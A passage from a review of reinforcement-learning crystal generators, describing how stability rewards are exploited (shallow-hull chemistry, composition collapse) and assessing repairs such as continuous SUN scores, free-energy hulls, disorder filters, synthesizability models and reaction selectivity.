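But the averages do show a broad change in chemistry. Training reduced the mean distance above the hull from 192 to 70 meV/atom, while the mean formation energy rose from −0.73 to −0.06 eV/atom. Subtracting the first from the second gives the mean hull energy at the crystals' compositions, which rose from about −0.93 to −0.13 eV/atom. The trained generator had moved towards elements that bond only weakly with one another. On a hull that shallow, even a crystal no more stable than its pure elements comes close to passing. In Chemeleon2,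 the final reward didn't cause this shift, so rewarding stability doesn't inevitably cause it.

### Collapse onto a few compositions

A generator can also raise its score by repeating a successful composition. When Park and Walsh removed the diversity terms from Chemeleon2's reward, the generator converged on nearly identical compositions, with small changes to the cell and the atoms' positions. A structure-matching tool still counted many of the resulting structures as unique and novel, so the remaining reward terms did not prevent the repetition.

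With the diversity terms restored, training on the larger dataset raised the mSUN rate from 15.9% to 61.3% by the paper's own measure. The share of unique crystals in a sample of 10,000 still fell from 99.4% to 88.7%. This may be partly because the diversity terms apply to a training batch of a few hundred crystals, while the test counts repeats among thousands.

In *PLaID++*, Xu, Desai and colleagues (2025) used pairs of crystals, one more stable than the other, to train a language model that writes crystals as text. When the text listed every atom's coordinates, stability and discovery moved in opposite directions.

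| Round of training | Stable crystals | Stable, unique and novel crystals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.35% | 2.93% |
| 2 | 13.47% | 2.23% |
| 3 | 15.94% | 1.69% |

By the third round, only about one stable crystal in nine was also unique and novel. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem with a text format based on the crystal's symmetry, in which one change affects every equivalent atom. They also made the model's choices more random with each round. Of the crystals the final version produced, 22.27% were stable and 7.74% were stable, unique and novel. They used one potential for the rewards and another for the evaluation, so these gains are less likely to come from a single potential's errors.

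A small sample can hide a collapse in a generator's discovery rate. Nazarov and colleagues tuned MiAD with a reward for stability and a penalty for departing from the original generator. With a weak penalty, 21.5% of the first 2,000 crystals were stable, unique and novel, compared with 12.65% for untuned MiAD. At 100,000 crystals, the tuned generator's rate was 3.19%, about a third of untuned MiAD's 9.36%.

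A stronger penalty preserved more of the diversity, but at 100,000 crystals their best generator had still made only about 10% more discoveries than untuned MiAD. The penalty limits repetition if it is strong enough, but it discourages every change from the original generator, useful or not. That may be why the weak penalty in Prakash and colleagues' experiment failed to stop the drift towards fluorine, which a rule about sparse hulls stopped directly.

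Training can also push a generator back towards known compounds. *Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR* (2026) reports this for one of two tuned generators. Its formulas' overlap with those in its training data rose sharply, while the share of unique crystals fell to roughly half. The other generator kept most of its uniqueness, so the effect depends on the model as well as the reward.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) penalize repetition in MatInvent, which they describe in *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*. The reward for a crystal falls with each previous occurrence of its structure or composition. Prakash and colleagues adapted their discount from this penalty, but they count only repeats within a group. MatInvent also usually uses the hull as a filter. Crystals must be unique, novel and within 100 meV/atom of the hull to earn a reward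 for a property such as magnetism. Being further below the hull doesn't increase the reward, though a crystal with a falsely low energy can still pass.

### Why filtering a pool is different

GNoME's filter also favours crystals with errors, but it can keep only those that substitution and random searching produce. Reinforcement learning changes how often the generator produces them. Prakash and colleagues tested this with a second version of OMatG, trained on the larger Alexandria database. Before reinforcement learning, only one in 1,000 of its crystals was a single element, and it didn't pass the mSUN test, so filtering would have returned no repacked elements. After training with an early version of the reward, 104 in 1,000 crystals were single elements that passed.

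GNoME's pool isn't completely fixed. Stable crystals become starting points for further substitutions, so a false positive can lead to similar ones. But nothing adjusts the substitution rules to produce whatever scores best, and DFT checks each candidate before it joins the list. GNoME's rule against known compositions would also have excluded every repacked element.

Cao and Wang write that retraining a generator on selected crystals encourages it to cover all of them, whereas reinforcement learning encourages it to concentrate on the highest-scoring kinds. They suspect that this helps explain reinforcement learning's better results. This concentration could also make collapse more likely.

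Prakash and colleagues compared their trained generator with simple selection. They drew 47,795 crystals from the original OMatG, about as many as a training run uses, and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores. The mSUN rate was only 7.7%, because most of these were already known, but 72 were strictly stable, unique and novel, compared with 7 from the trained generator.

The comparison favours training because the selection used only stability, while the final reward also included novelty and diversity. At the original generator's rate of 13.4%, roughly 6,400 of the 47,795 crystals would meet the mSUN standard, before allowing for extra duplicates. Selecting for both novelty and stability could probably have filled most of the 2,500 places with crystals that met it. The advantage of training is that the improved generator can keep producing candidates at the higher rate, without generating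 and discarding so many others.

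## Which repairs bring the target closer to the goal

Prakash and colleagues added guards to their reward that block particular exploits, but the target is still computed stability. Other proposed repairs change how the stability score works, check the convex hull it is computed from, or test for something it leaves out. Most of them help, but a search that selects for the repaired score can find crystals that pass the new test and are no closer to being useful materials.

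### A stability score without a sharp cutoff

The usual benchmark test gives full credit to a crystal 99 meV/atom above the hull and none to a crystal at 101. Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, replace this cutoff with a straight line:

stability score = 1 − E_hull/(429 meV/atom)

A crystal on or below the hull scores 1 for stability, a crystal 100 meV/atom above it scores 0.77, and anything more than 429 meV/atom above it scores 0. The score also replaces the yes-or-no checks for uniqueness and novelty with distances that reflect how similar two crystals are in composition and atomic spacing. The arsenate K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ would then get little credit for novelty if the known phosphate were in the training data. The overall score is the product of the stability, uniqueness and novelty parts, and a user can weight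 each one separately.

The energy part needs no extra computation, because benchmarks already compute hull distances, but it also adds no new information about synthesis. Negishi and colleagues warn that the score is not a probability of synthesis, and that such a generous limit may credit more crystals that nobody can make.

Using the score as a reward went badly at first. After Negishi and colleagues trained Chemeleon2 on it, a sample of 10,000 crystals contained only 287 compositions, and 900 of the crystals were CsHg₅. Only 4.8% passed the ordinary test for stable, unique and novel crystals. They suspect that the generator repeated itself because training compared crystals only within batches of 160. The averaging may also have contributed, because if a generator keeps repeating k compositions that are all equally far apart, the average distance between its crystals is 1 − 1/k of the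 maximum. Ten compositions are therefore enough to score 90%.

Giving uniqueness ten times the weight raised the number of compositions to 1,980 and the ordinary pass rate to 39.5%. The three most common compositions then all contained actinium.

### Reporting how well the hull is known

Prakash and colleagues split their results by the number of reference phases behind each stability claim, and they ask that benchmarks report results the same way. This addresses the problem of competing phases missing from the reference set. It takes little extra work, because the program already has the list of phases when it builds the hull.

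A published hull distance does not show which phases were used to calculate it. *One phase can overturn a stability verdict* (2026) examines a disputed compound of magnesium, iridium and hydrogen, which one study had placed about 60 meV/atom above the hull. The paper rebuilds the hull and traces the disagreement to individual phases. It also checks whether the unit cells in the reference data are large enough to represent the compounds chemists have measured.

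A count of reference phases would not show whether they are relevant to the decomposition that matters, or whether a single missing phase would change the result. Crediting a generator only on well-populated hulls can also steer it back to familiar chemistry. The count is therefore more useful as a warning beside each claim than as a score, and a list of the phases that set the hull at that composition would be better still.

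### Free energies at synthesis temperature

Some compounds are stable only at high temperatures, so a hull calculated at absolute zero will wrongly classify them as unstable. *Thermodynamics-Informed Machine Learning for Energy Materials Discovery* (2026) describes how to fix this by building the hull from free energies at the temperature of interest. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to calculate how the atoms vibrate, which largely determines the entropy of an ordered crystal.

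*Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* (Tadge, Sanz Rodrigo and Crovetto, 2026) uses DFT for the energies and MatterSim, a machine-learned potential, for the vibrations. The vibration step takes a few minutes per compound on a standard computer node. The resulting chart shows the most stable compound at each temperature and gas pressure, and an experimenter can use it to choose furnace conditions.

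Chemists have made V₃O₅, V₆O₁₁ and Cu₃P, although they lie about 80, 50 and 27 meV/atom above the ordinary hull. In the new calculations, all three become stable at higher temperatures. The predicted phase boundaries differ from those derived from measured data by 270 K on average. The predictions are closer to published synthesis conditions, with four of eight compounds falling inside the predicted ranges and the other four missing by 50 to 200 K.

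Tadge and colleagues find that the remaining error comes mainly from the DFT formation energies, which still differ from experiment by 55 to 73 meV/atom on average after correction. More accurate vibrational calculations therefore won't remove most of it. Their method also leaves out configurational entropy, so it doesn't fix predictions of artificially ordered compounds such as TbSmSeO₂.

In *Inverse design of superconductors and semiconductors with differentiable foundation models* (2026), the comparison was usable for only ten of 45 new crystal designs. For the other 35, the candidate or an important competitor failed a stability or fitting test.

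Searching for low free energy would also introduce a new source of error. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists softening among the known faults of machine-learned potentials, which tend to make crystals seem less stiff than they are. A softer crystal vibrates more slowly and has more entropy, which lowers its free energy, so the search could favor the crystals whose stiffness the potential underestimates most.

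### Filters for disorder and unusable elements

The disorder classifier needs only a chemical formula, so screening a whole database with it takes almost no computation. It did well in the arc-melting study by Di Gianluca and colleagues, where none of the 14 targets with a disorder probability above 50% formed an ordered structure. But filtering with it discards useful disordered materials, such as some battery cathodes. Using it as a reward could also push a generator towards elements that are rare in the classifier's training data, including actinium.

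Excluding elements is simpler still. For one of their lists, Di Gianluca and colleagues removed every compound containing technetium, promethium, actinium, thorium, protactinium, uranium, neptunium, plutonium or thallium. Chemeleon2 produced actinium compounds, which suggests that such a rule belongs in the reward as well as in the final filter. But the rule can't identify a useful compound. Replacing the actinium in AcScPd₂ with lanthanum would satisfy it without showing that the new compound is useful.

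In hindsight, three rules would have kept every target that formed an ordered structure in the arc-melting study: a target must have a disorder probability below 20%, lie below the hull in the Open Quantum Materials Database, and be dynamically stable. The first two rules use existing data or a quick prediction, and Di Gianluca and colleagues checked the third with MatterSim, so none of the rules needs new DFT calculations.

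The dynamic test caught failures that the other two rules missed. For eight targets, every structure below the hull was dynamically unstable, and none of these targets formed. They include LaNiSi₃ and GdFeGe₃, which had low disorder probabilities and lay well below the hull.

The rules do less well at finding new compounds. Eight of the 11 targets that met them formed an ordered structure, but only three were previously unreported compounds in the predicted structure. That is 27% of the 11, compared with 9% for all 34 targets. Known ordered compounds easily meet these rules, so a search that used no other criteria could return mostly known compounds.

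### Learning from compounds that chemists have made

Synthesizability models address the goal more directly by learning from records of successful syntheses, but those records contain very few failures.

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier without reliable negative examples. In a common version, the program takes a random sample of the unlabelled compounds, provisionally treats them as failures, and trains a classifier to separate them from compounds that chemists have made. It then scores the unlabelled compounds outside the sample. After many rounds with different samples, it averages each compound's scores. The more closely a compound resembles known ones, the higher its average score.

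Developers usually report the share of compounds already made that a model recognizes, often 80% to 90%. This is weak evidence, because a model that accepted every compound would score 100%.

A test on later data is more demanding. In *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, Ebrahimzadeh, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained a model on Materials Project entries up to August 2018 and tested it on 12,784 entries from 2019 to 2025, of which chemists had made only 130. With a lenient threshold, the model identified 97.6% of the 130. Its ranking was less impressive. It placed a made compound above an unlabelled one 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its average precision was 0.099, about ten times what a random order would give.

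Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also compared the model with a hull cutoff of 100 meV/atom. Across their full dataset, the model accepted 94.3% of the compounds that had been made and the cutoff accepted 84.0%, while both accepted roughly the same number of unlabelled compounds. But about two thirds of that dataset was the model's training data, so the comparison favours the model.

### Reaction selectivity as a yardstick

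*Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, by Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, offers another way to test these models without a record of failures. It compares their predictions with the hull distance and with a measure of reaction selectivity, Γ, which estimates how strongly a recipe favours the target over unwanted products:

Γ = 0.16 ΔG + 0.56 C₁ + 0.28 C₂

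Here ΔG is the energy change when the starting materials form the target, and is negative if the reaction releases energy. C₁ measures how strongly the same starting materials favour the best competing product over the target. C₂ measures how readily the finished target reacts with leftover starting material. A lower Γ is better.

LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ lie almost equally far above the hull, at 31 and 33 meV/atom, but their published recipes have Γ values of 102 and 40 meV/atom. Working back from the formula shows that the reaction that forms LaNb₃O₉ releases about twice as much energy as the one that forms LaGaO₃. But LaNbO₄ competes with LaNb₃O₉ and forms even more readily from the same two oxides. LaNb₃O₉ can also turn into LaNbO₄ by reacting with leftover lanthanum oxide.

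For a crystal that nobody has made, the program lists possible pairs of starting materials, calculates Γ at several temperatures and keeps the lowest value. Of 2,495 published reactions for making three-element oxides, 92% had a Γ below 100 meV/atom, so Schlesinger and colleagues consider higher values a sign that synthesis is unlikely. This isn't a strict limit, since LaNb₃O₉ is an exception at 102 meV/atom.

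Γ captures some of the competition that stopped the A-Lab's reactions, and calculating it takes minutes per material with a machine-learned potential, or hours with DFT. But it leaves out diffusion and the formation of the first seed crystals, and the program handles only recipes with at most two solid starting materials and no solid by-products. Unknown competitors can make Γ look too low, just as they make a crystal look too stable, so a search for low Γ could drift towards the same poorly explored systems as a search for low hull energy.

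### Four models tested on generated crystals

Schlesinger and colleagues used Chemeleon to generate 2,673 three-element oxides that are not in the ICSD or the Materials Project, then ran four synthesizability models on them.

| Model | Input | Unlabelled examples in training | Accepted, all 2,673 | Accepted, the 1,057 within 100 meV/atom of the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | Formula | Hypothetical compounds from two databases | 77% | 89% |
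| SynCoTrain | Structure | Hypothetical oxides from the Materials Project | 72% | 77% |
| PU-CGCNN | Structure | Hypothetical compounds from the Materials Project | 50% | 58% |
| SynthNN | Formula | Artificially generated formulas | 14% | 23% |

Only 40% of the low-energy group had a Γ below 100 meV/atom, so the first three models look too optimistic. This is clearer among the 679 crystals more than 200 meV/atom above the hull. These models accepted between 39% and 66% of them, although making any of them would be exceptional.

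SynthNN came closest to the thermodynamic measures. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that its artificial formulas exposed it to more unrealistic compounds, whereas hypothetical compounds in databases often resemble real ones. SynthNN's training also gives less weight to ambiguous examples.

But SynthNN's overall acceptance rate is close to the thermodynamic one even though the two select largely different crystals. SynthNN accepted 377 crystals, and 427 met both thermodynamic limits (100 meV/atom for the hull distance and for Γ). Only about 170 crystals, or 40% of the 427, were in both groups, so more than half of the crystals SynthNN accepted failed at least one limit.

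All four models gave the same answer for only about 14% of the crystals. Nobody has tried to make these crystals, so the test can't show which model is right. The test also favors models that agree with thermodynamics, so a model that had only learned to estimate hull distance would do well without adding anything to the thermodynamic measures. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that current synthesizability models are probably no more useful than those measures.

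In the paired comparison by Okabe and colleagues, a model trained on the experimental record did better than hull energy, which is some evidence on the other side. But when Prein and colleagues used such a model to choose targets, all but one of the compounds they made were already known, as one would expect from a model that gives higher scores to compounds that resemble known ones.

### A synthesizability screen of GNoME

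In *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied two such models to 554,054 GNoME crystals. One scores a crystal's formula, its symmetry and the kinds of position its atoms occupy, and the other scores the full structure. The structural model accepted 63% of the crystals, but only 92,310 (17%) passed both models.

Xin and colleagues also found 17 GNoME crystals that chemists had recently made, and 11 of these (65%) passed both models. That is about four times the rate for GNoME as a whole, so the screen seems informative. But the sample is small, and the threshold can be arbitrary. Four of the 17 are ruthenium oxides with the same structure and a different rare-earth metal in each. The screen accepted the holmium compound, which scored 0.51 on the first model, and rejected the dysprosium compound, which scored 0.47, although chemists have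 made both.

The four-element crystals have a larger problem. The screen accepted 55,619 of them, and 81% contain three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made. In 39,067 of the accepted crystals, or about 70%, at least two of those metals differ in atomic radius by less than 15%, a traditional rule of thumb for metals that can mix. Metals of similar size don't always mix, but the similarity makes these crystals suspect.

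Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't handle this kind of disorder. A synthesizability model therefore needs to be used with a disorder filter and a novelty check that recognizes disordered parent structures.

### Laboratory results in the training loop

Experiments could supply the data on failed syntheses that synthesizability models lack. Recatala-Gomez and colleagues propose a loop in which a generator suggests crystals, an automated laboratory tries to make them, and the failed attempts are used to retrain the synthesizability model. This would correct the target with evidence from outside the calculations.

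Speed is the main limit. The A-Lab averaged about 21 recipes a day. At that pace, testing the 48,000 crystals that Prakash and colleagues scored in one eight-hour training run would take more than six years, even at one recipe per crystal. Recatala-Gomez and colleagues describe a faster robot that completed 688 experiments in eight days, but it mixed photocatalyst formulations. Many inorganic solids need hot furnaces or thin-film equipment, which are harder to automate.

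Recent work has mostly used experimental feedback to improve synthesis recipes. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents ran 18 experiments on thin films of LiCoO₂, a well-known battery material, and found that the best films grew between 650 and 690 °C. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) describes a system that takes starting conditions from the literature, measures the products quickly and chooses the next conditions to try. Both could make a given compound easier to produce, but neither uses the results to change which crystals a generator proposes.

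Laboratory labels can also mislead. One failed recipe is a poor negative example, because another recipe may work. False successes may do more damage, because a generator trained on false successes such as the A-Lab's original label for Mg₃NiO₄ would learn to propose more solid solutions.

Laboratories are still too slow to supply a reward, but they can already test the filters. Suppose that 30% of the crystals a filter accepts can be made, compared with 10% of those it rejects. Trying to make about 62 crystals from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With six recipes per crystal, the A-Lab could do this in about five weeks, plus the time people need to check the diffraction data by hand. Di Gianluca and colleagues recommend testing compositions that nobody has examined, because most of the models learned from compounds that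 chemists had already made. They also recommend publishing the failures along with the successes.
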